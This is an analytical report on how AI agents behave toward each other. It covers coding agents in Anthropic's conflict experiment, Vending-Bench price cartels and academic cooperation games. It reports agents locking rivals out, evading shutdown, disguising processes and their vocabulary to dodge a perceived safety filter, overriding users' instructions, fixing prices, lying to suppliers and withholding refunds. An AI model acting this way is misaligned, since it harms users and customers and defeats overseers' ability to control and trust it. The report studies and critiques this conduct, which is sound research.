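Anthropic concludes that good conduct towards other agents is independent of capability, even though Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained when the model appeared in June 2026, made peace far more often than the two oldest models. Anthropic bases this on how agents behaved before the truces. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked their rivals out first, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so a 98% truce rate is compatible with agents often using force before making peace.

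Even so, "independent" is too strong. Anthropic's newer models differ from its older ones in both training and capability, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. For example, Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. Anthropic also blames the older models' failures on their inability to consider other agents' goals, and more capable models may be better at considering them.

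The runs better support the narrower claim that capability can bring about either a peaceful settlement or the use of force sooner. An agent that is good at working out what others want will realise sooner that they have conflicting orders, and an agent that is good with computers can lock the others out sooner. The number of successful lockouts is also a poor measure of how inclined a model is to lock out its rivals, because a weaker model may have tried and failed, so counting attempts would be fairer.

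Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives separate evidence that good conduct doesn't rise steadily with capability. Anthropic put each model through about 2,900 simulated sessions, most of them without other agents, and had another model score its behaviour. Mythos 5 was slightly more reckless in using tools than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but much less reckless than Sonnet 4.6. Measurements of its internal activity also suggested that it sometimes recognised an action as wrong while taking it, in which case a better understanding of the rules would not have been enough to stop it.

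A lockout may influence a truce even after the agent reverses it. An agent that has just shown it can take over the machine would do better than its rivals if negotiations failed. Counting whose language survived in these runs would show whether the agents that used force first got better terms.

### Truces that gave up users' instructions

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing how well the program performed in each language and keeping the best version. In the run that Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust agent planned the test and expected to win. Rust is known for producing fast programs, so the test was likely to favour it. In its reasoning, the agent called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure because it gives the desired answer. The Go and TypeScript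 agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a deal made without them. On this view, stronger models will get better at communicating and coordinating, but their joint actions may not remain what their users want.

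At least two of the three users were going to be disappointed whatever the agents did, since the program could end up in only one language. The problem is that the agents chose the language with a performance test that no user had approved. The test ignored other reasons a user might have had, such as wanting TypeScript because the rest of the team already knew it. It also made the Rust user the likely winner from the start, whereas drawing lots would have given each user a one-in-three chance. The agents could instead have kept all three versions and asked people to choose.

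The losing agents had good reason to concede if the alternative was a fight that would leave the program unusable, because their users would lose nothing by it. Compared with asking a person to decide, though, conceding could lose their users everything they wanted. The agents seem to have kept to the result even though nothing penalised them for breaking it, so Anthropic's term "commitment device" makes the contest sound more binding than it was.

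How bad this is depends on who the users are. Three colleagues at one company might be content with a fast program in any language, and their employer would certainly prefer that to a four-hour fight. Three separate customers would have more reason to complain, since a deal between the agents against their interests would amount to collusion.

Anthropic's definition of a truce includes both a contest like this and a joint request for human help, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5's truces left the decision to people. Separate counts would be more useful to anyone considering deploying such agents.

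The system card also describes a less dramatic case in which agents agreed to override a person's instruction. The person had told an agent not to edit a job that was already running. A supervising agent told it to make the edit anyway, and the first agent treated this as approval, although both had acknowledged the original instruction.

### An accidental fight between agents solving maths problems

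The system card also reports an unplanned "multiagent turf war". Anthropic had Mythos 5 agents working on maths problems, and a fault in the software that launched them sometimes put several in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some started new processes under disguised names, and others launched decoys or left scripts running in the background to remove duplicates.

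The agents' tasks were compatible, since one agent could solve its problem without stopping another from solving its own, but they fought over the resources they needed to do the work. In one respect this case is more worrying than the experiment, because even if a company checks that it hasn't given two agents contradictory orders, they can still fight over a shared resource.

Some of these agents also misread what was happening, but differently from those in the experiment. They thought an automatic safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down when it found certain keywords, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". No such filter was involved, but if there had been one, they would have been trying to evade their developer's oversight. This suggests that agents may resist a safeguard as well as a rival when they can't tell which one is interfering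 with them.

Anthropic found this case by using automated tools to monitor most of its internal traffic, which included everyday work and tests. It found only one such case, and says that these fights were rarer than other problems that appeared in less than 0.01% of completions (single stretches of model output). This low rate does not show that shared workspaces are safe, because most agents have no other agent to fight. If one completion in 10,000 came from agents that had ended up in the same workspace by accident, fights would account for only 0.01% of completions even if every such encounter led to one. Measuring the danger of shared workspaces would also require counting the times that agents shared one peacefully.

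### How far the experiment applies elsewhere

The most obvious objection is that the researchers caused the conflict themselves by giving the agents contradictory orders and full control of the machine. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions seldom occur together in normal use, and it treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict grows and ends but not how often one starts. That seems right, and it applies to the 98% as much as to the sabotage. The maths case shows that conflict can occur without contradictory orders, but it is a single incident, so it weakens the objection only slightly.

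Security specialists have put more emphasis on permissions. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* quotes Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security firm BreachLock, who calls conflict "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act on them. Narrower permissions, which a later section covers, would have prevented the lockouts but not the conflict. An agent that has to install a new version of a program needs permission to replace the old one, and that permission also lets it overwrite someone else's work.

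The agents in each run were also copies of one model, and it is hard to say which way this affected the results. Copies may escalate at the same pace because they react to interference in the same way. But they may find it easier to make peace, since each is likely to propose terms the others find reasonable. Mythos 5 might do worse against a model that never stops fighting. For instance, if it removed its defences as a gesture of goodwill, an Opus 4.6 agent might take over. Mixing models within a run would test this, and would be closer to what happens when different companies' agents meet. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher whom TechRadar also quotes, thinks two such agents could cause an incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority.

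Mythos 5 may also have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, it raises this possibility unprompted about as often as Opus 4.8 and somewhat more often than other recent models. When researchers altered its internal activity to make it less suspicious, its behaviour in their main tests didn't change dramatically. Suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain most of the truces, although those tests covered other situations.

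Anthropic also did not run the experiment with people. Three engineers who kept finding their work overwritten would probably ask around before disabling anyone's account, but their situation would differ because they would have colleagues to ask and jobs to lose.

### Evidence from real use

Anthropic says the experiment was inspired by behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but it doesn't describe that behaviour or say whether the maths case was the source. Anderson reviews three of the best-known incidents of the past year, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and AISI's security tests, and in all three the agents caused harm by working together rather than against one another. Anderson still expects that more aggressive training could make agents push so hard to finish their tasks that small mistakes lead to conflict, even where everybody is supposed to be cooperating.

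Milder collisions are common. *When Agents Collide* (2026) discusses research on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and reports that uncoordinated coding agents working in parallel often produce changes that clash. Mopathi (2026) warns that two agents editing the same copy of a project can overwrite each other's files, spoil each other's tests, or make changes that are correct separately but don't work together. These are coordination failures, with no sign of sabotage. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the code and not allow it to add its changes to the main version. A clash then holds up a change until somebody resolves it, whereas the agents in Anthropic's experiment could overwrite one another directly on a running machine.

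## How agents form cartels and break them

The coding agents' truce ended a fight that could have left all their users with a broken program, but a truce between competing sellers ends a price war that was helping their customers. Suppose three sellers run vending machines side by side and all buy drinks at $1.50 a bottle. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, each seller gains by undercutting the others, and the price falls until it is close to $1.50. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If the sellers agree to charge $2.15 instead, customers pay about 65 cents more per bottle.

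That money only moves from buyers to sellers, but the agreement also destroys some value. A tourist who would pay up to $2 for a drink doesn't buy one from a machine that charges $2.15, so a sale that could have created 50 cents of value never happens. The sellers earn more, but sellers and customers together gain less.

### Why a price agreement is hard to keep

Suppose each bottle costs a seller $1.50, and 90 customers a day will buy one at about $2.15. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each serves 30 customers and makes a profit of $19.50 a day. A seller that drops its price to $2.14 serves all 90 and makes $57.60. If the others then permanently cut their prices to $1.50, nobody makes a profit from the next day on.

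Per customer, a loyal member of the cartel earns a third of $0.65 every day, while a cheat earns $0.64 once. If δ is the discount factor (the weight a seller gives tomorrow relative to today), loyalty pays at least as well as cheating when

(0.65 / 3) / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.64,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.66. With more sellers, each member's share shrinks but a cheat still gets the whole market, so the threshold rises to about 0.80 for five sellers and 0.87 for eight.

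The threshold also depends on how the other sellers respond.

| Response to a one-cent cut | Discount factor needed to deter the cut |
|---|---|
| Sell at cost from the next day | 0.66 |
| Sell at cost after a week | 0.94 |
| Match the $2.14 price from the next day | 0.992 |

Matching is a weak punishment because the cheat keeps its one day of high profit and afterwards loses only a third of a cent per customer. Even so, a firm that discounts the future by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997, which is high enough for all three rows. Sellers that can see each other's prices every day should therefore find a cartel fairly easy to sustain, unless they expect it to end soon or doubt that the others will keep to it. (The calculation assumes that a cheat can serve every customer. A machine that runs out of bottles gains less by cheating.)

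### The agreement of July 2026

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, runs a simulation in which models manage vending machines for a year. The company's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which one model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

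In July 2026, the competitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They knew their rivals were AI models, but human pseudonyms hid which was which. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one game, in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

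*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report, describes what followed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to the simulated management because Sol had competed and not committed fraud. But when Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never acted.

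Sol's move makes sense if it expected the agreement to last only until the stock ran out. Two days of loyalty would earn about $0.43 per customer, less than the $0.64 from cheating at once. Over a longer period, whether cheating was more profitable depends on how Sol expected the others to respond. Only the final balance counts in the Arena, so money earned in January is worth as much as money earned in December, but all the agents know when the year ends. If rivals were certain to cut their prices to cost, cheating would be more profitable than loyalty only in the last two days. If they would only match the cut, as Opus did, it would be more profitable at any point in the last 127 days.

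Opus 5 broke far more agreements than Sol, although the story makes Sol look like the least reliable partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These counts don't show how likely each model was to keep an agreement, because a model that joins more agreements has more chances to break them.

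It is also unclear how bad a broken truce is. The agent that breaks it deceives its partners, but if the truce was a price agreement, customers gain when it collapses. Here they saved only a cent a bottle, though repeated undercutting could have saved them up to 65 cents. An agent that always keeps its promises is a better partner in a joint venture and also a better member of a cartel. Agents serve customers best by refusing to join a cartel at all, so an evaluation should count the agreements a model proposes or accepts separately from the ones it breaks.

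### Collusion without a private channel

Anthropic tested price competition in a simpler game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

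Sellers with identical costs would charge identical prices even without colluding if competition pushed the price down to their cost of 10. Collusion differs in how far the price stays above cost, and Anthropic's account gives no final prices for the version without a private channel. Anthropic calls the result collusion, which suggests that prices stayed high, but the size of the harm to buyers is unknown.

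A public board could support high prices by making cheating visible at once, which moves the sellers from the second row of the table above to the first. Similarity between agents could also support high prices. If all the sellers run the same model and always choose the same price, a price cut never wins customers from other sellers, so they have no reason to make one, even without threats or patience. But similar agents can also all defect together, as Anthropic's agents did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

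Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) covers findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make goods more expensive. Language models can also propose a deal in words and explain why it suits everybody. An investigator can at least read those messages, whereas agents that coordinate through a public board leave only their prices.

### Results through 2026

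The Arena became known for cartels in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 formed one to fix prices, as Futurism reported. Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly. The table summarises the later rounds. Balances from different rounds are not directly comparable, because each model's earnings depend on its opponents.

| Round | Result in the Arena | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 joined some, but fewer than earlier Claude models |
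| June (5 games) | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 refused |
| July (6 games) | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| September (4 games) | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

The July balances come from TechFeed. Opus 5's average of $11,182 is a separate figure from the single-player test, though TechRepublic presents it as a result of the competition. That average was a record, but Opus 5 came second in the Arena. It was also only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's average, and had a margin of error of $2,094.

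Fable 5 was the model most inclined to collude in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also planned to control a competitor's prices by making the competitor dependent on it for supplies.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance could explain the difference. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But even relative to total emails, its rate of messages about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

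No cartels formed in September, although the models had opportunities to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Yet all three models deceived their suppliers. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately invented the number. A model can therefore stop colluding with rivals while still lying to suppliers, and a single score for business ethics would hide that change.

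### Whether honest agents are easier to cheat

Opus 4.8 is the clearest case of a developer accepting weaker commercial performance in return for better conduct. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but scammers fooled it more easily and it got worse deals from other agents.

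Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier models' deception in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices. In one game, it considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't return to the agreed price. The system card's more favourable account is based on the single-player test, which has no competing sellers to collude with.

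The missing training also can't explain all of the lost profit. Both models were tested at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

The missing training alone doesn't seem to explain why Opus 4.8 did so much worse with more time to think. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At the higher setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often and may have forgotten more. It also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and kept the price of Coke high after customers had stopped buying, mistakes that have little to do with resisting a scam. The 27% gap at high effort is probably closer to the effect of the missing training, though the two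 models may differ in other ways.

A trade-off is plausible because an agent that practises against liars and is rewarded for profit may learn both to spot lies and to tell them. The later Claude models fit this pattern to some extent. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Opus 5 was hard to scam but also lied to suppliers and formed cartels. Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and averaged $9,235 in the single-player test, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. However, measuring the trade-off properly would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they received the training, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

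GPT-5.5's results show that the trade-off can be avoided. In an earlier Arena round, it made more money than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes from other suppliers and refused every refund. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded all its customers, though it did join some price cartels in that round. In June, it refused all of Fable 5's invitations to collude and still finished ahead of Fable 5. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-player balance of any model in September, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

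Opus 5 may not have gained much from dishonesty. It paid $8.54 in refunds over its six Arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. If Opus owed its customers about as much as Sol did, refusing to pay saved it around $108 a game, or less than 2% of its final balance. False quotes to suppliers could be worth more, since they lower the cost of every bottle, but nobody has separated their effect from ordinary haggling.

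The trade-off therefore looks like a problem with particular training methods. An agent needs to recognise a false quote or a fraudulent supplier, but it can do so without making false claims itself. A developer could reward an agent for refusing bad deals and penalise it for lying, although the penalty works only if the developer can detect the lies. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.8 card that it is working on ways to improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.

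### What the instruction to maximise profit explains

Vending-Bench tells each model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. A model that lies under this instruction is arguably only playing a game, much as an honest person may bluff at poker. Several models also recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real.

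Poker players, however, have all agreed to a game in which bluffing is normal, whereas the vending machine operator was told nothing about lying or price-fixing. Many employees told by a manager to "do whatever it takes" would still assume that this excluded crime. Opus 5 seems to have understood the legal limits, since it recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed minimum prices and a division of products between sellers.

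The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 behaved so differently under it, but it may have made misconduct more likely in models already inclined to it. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. The same approach might work less well in a market, because price-fixing is different from coercion. Running the Arena twice with the same models, once with the current prompt and once with an added ban on deception and collusion, would show how much of the misconduct depends on the prompt's wording.

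A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 usually cited possible punishment when it turned down unethical options, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. Opus 4.8 might therefore behave better in a real market, where penalties are more serious than in a simulation, or worse in a market where it expects not to be caught. Anthropic's audits may not show which is more likely. According to its system card, Opus 5 is the company's most aligned model yet on its automated behavioural audit, but it joined or proposed a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

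## Whether more capable models reach better joint outcomes

In most of the tests below, the agents' cooperation harms nobody outside the group, unlike a cartel's, so a higher total for the agents is a better joint outcome. More capable models may not come closer to the best possible total, because capability can affect it in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A more capable agent understands its task better, so it sees what the rules reward and makes fewer mistakes. It also predicts other agents better, so it knows whom to ask for help and what a partner will do next. Greater capability may change whether the agent chooses to cooperate, sometimes for the worse. For example, an agent that can work out the payoffs of a single-round prisoner's dilemma will see that it gains by defecting.

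Suppose a shared task succeeds only if an agent works out what information it needs, asks the colleague who has it and gets an answer. A weak model completes each of the first two steps 60% of the time and answers 90% of the requests it receives. A stronger model completes each of the first two steps 90% of the time but answers only 40% of requests. Teams of either model complete 32% of their tasks, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 both equal 0.324. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that capability made no difference, even though the stronger model was much better at the first two steps and much less likely to answer requests.

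### Early results in both directions

Long before language models could act as agents, Joel Leibo and colleagues found that greater capability could lead to either more conflict or more cooperation, depending on the game (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). They trained pairs of neural networks on two simple video games. In Gathering, the players collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the rival from the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were close by when one caught it. Larger networks fired at each other more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack.

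The proposed explanation was that larger networks can learn harder behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. On this account, extra capability makes agents better at whatever difficult behaviour the game rewards, whether or not it is cooperative.

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), put language models in charge of a shared resource. In one version, five agents fished a lake where the remaining stock doubled each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. Together they could take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but taking much more would empty the lake. Only the strongest models of the time kept the fishery going, and even they failed in nearly half their runs. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller models as using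 up the resource "despite good intentions". This suggests that those models didn't understand how their catches would add up, a problem that greater capability should fix.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested a game in which an agent that understands the incentives has a reason not to cooperate. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% and then paid out equally to everyone in the group. When all seven are in one group, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every member, so the contributor loses about 0.77 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

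Each round, the agents could also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. Each agent had a separate allowance of 20 tokens for this and could keep whatever it didn't spend. An agent earned 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

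| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

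The last five rows show reasoning models, which think at length before answering, and all of them contributed less than the four conventional models. In the experiment the game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

In the three o3-mini rows, however, the model contributed more with more reasoning effort, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. But it also earned less. At high effort, its contributions should have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent, yet it ended with 37, fewer than if nobody had contributed. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game (four for each one spent on it), so the agents, though willing to contribute and to enforce contributions, must have destroyed more tokens through punishment than their contributions added.

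All five reasoning entries are also OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of OpenAI's training. The prompt gave the agents no goal, so a model that kept its tokens was not disobeying an instruction. A principal who wanted the model to consider the group could have told it to.

### When helping is free

Yadav and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and cooperate with the others, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of one model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four of 100 pieces of information. Every agent started with ten pieces and always had two tasks open. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send as much as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy.

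The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task once it is complete. Requests made in one round allow a submission in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program averaged 204 tasks, which is used as the optimum. In normal play, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that optimum, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

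To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In the first version, the system requested every missing piece for the agents, so they mainly had to decide whether to answer. In the second, it answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit their work. The researchers attribute poor results in the first version to a problem with cooperation and poor results in the second to a problem with competence. The first column below shows the share of requests that each model answered truthfully in normal play, and the others show its output as a share of the optimum.

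| Model | Requests answered | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108% | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 60% | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 6% | 30% | 14% |

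(Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% because it also sent information that nobody had asked for.)

There is strong evidence that o3 was unwilling to cooperate. It did nearly perfect work when replies were guaranteed, so it understood the task. In the private notes that agents wrote before acting, o3 explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. o3 seems to have thought it should trade information that it could have given away at no loss to itself. That is a mistake about the situation, so even in o3's case misunderstanding and unwillingness are hard to separate.

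The evidence that o3-mini is uncooperative is weaker. Yadav and colleagues class it as uncooperative because it reached only 17% when the system made the requests. Yet in normal play it answered 95% of requests, more than any model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perfect requesting should have raised its output, but output fell by two thirds. The volume of messages may be the cause, because the automated system asked every holder of every missing piece. o3-mini's teams exchanged about 1,570 messages a run under this system, compared with about 450 in normal play. The load was manageable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent few messages in normal play and still coped with the increase. But if o3-mini could not keep up with the requests, that is a limit of competence, which Yadav and colleagues class as a failure to cooperate.

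The broader claim, that capability does not predict cooperation, rests on eight models. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 with the share of tasks completed (p = 0.71). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with capability helping a lot, hurting a lot or doing nothing. Reliably detecting even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models. A chat rating is also a loose measure of how well a model works as an agent.

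Among models from the same company, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4.1-mini. The only exception was o3, which did worse than o3-mini. The study shows that a capable model can do very badly at a trivially easy form of cooperation. Capability therefore doesn't guarantee good joint outcomes, though the two may still be related.

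Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. They spelled out the best policy in the prompt, paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for every piece shared, or hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, along with public messages and its own earlier notes.

| Model | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
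| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the diagnosis that it was unwilling to share without a reward. Even then, it completed only about half of the possible tasks. For o3-mini, the bonus was the least effective of the three interventions, another sign that unwillingness was not its main problem. GPT-5-mini gained most from a few sentences of instructions, which took it from 39% of the optimum to about 77%. An operator who doesn't know why a team is failing could start with instructions, since they cost less than bonuses. Hiding information is riskier, because it helped the weaker cooperators but removed signals that Claude Sonnet 4 had apparently been using.

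### Longer memories

A model that can take in more text is in one sense more capable, and repeated play supports cooperation only if players remember earlier rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more memory helps. Two or three copies of a model played a repeated game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each one, and saw between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. The study tested seven openly available models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

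With no memory, most models rarely cooperated. A short memory raised cooperation sharply, as the theory of repeated games predicts. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation then fell as memory grew longer. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher. The table shows cooperation rates for three of the models.

| Model and game | 2 rounds remembered | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
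|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, public goods | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two GPT-OSS models come from the same OpenAI family and differ mainly in size. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger model cooperated perfectly while the smaller one's cooperation collapsed, but in the public goods game both ended up contributing almost nothing. Whether size helped depended on the game, much as in Leibo's experiments.

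To separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues gave five models an 80-round history of a trust game in which all but the last two rounds were invented and showed steady cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the models could handle a long history. They had cooperated less because old defections stayed in the record and kept prompting retaliation. When an agent that remembered 80 rounds played one that remembered two, the one with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. Forgetting a defection has roughly the same effect as forgiving it, and tit-for-tat players need some forgiveness to stop retaliating against each other.

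Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. The largest gap found was for Llama 3.3 70B, which in one case cooperated in every round without reasoning but in only 7% of rounds when it had to reason first. Models that kept cooperating also mentioned past defections, but wrote more about the long-term benefits of cooperation.

The researchers then trained the small model Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round memory, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also rose in the other three games. They had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have just learned to cooperate whatever the other players do. Matches between copies of the model can't show whether it learned this or learned to think ahead. Only a match against a defector would show whether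 the model protects itself or keeps cooperating while it is exploited.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Agents can also cooperate out of habit, even when cooperating achieves nothing. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents paid into a shared fund to prevent a catastrophe. Each agent started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, the agents kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they all lost what they had left with probability p.

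If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each is left with 20. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by reaching the target exactly when p is above 1/2.

The table covers games in which all six agents ran the same model. Its last column shows the share of the best possible average payoff that the group lost. Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even at zero risk.

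| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
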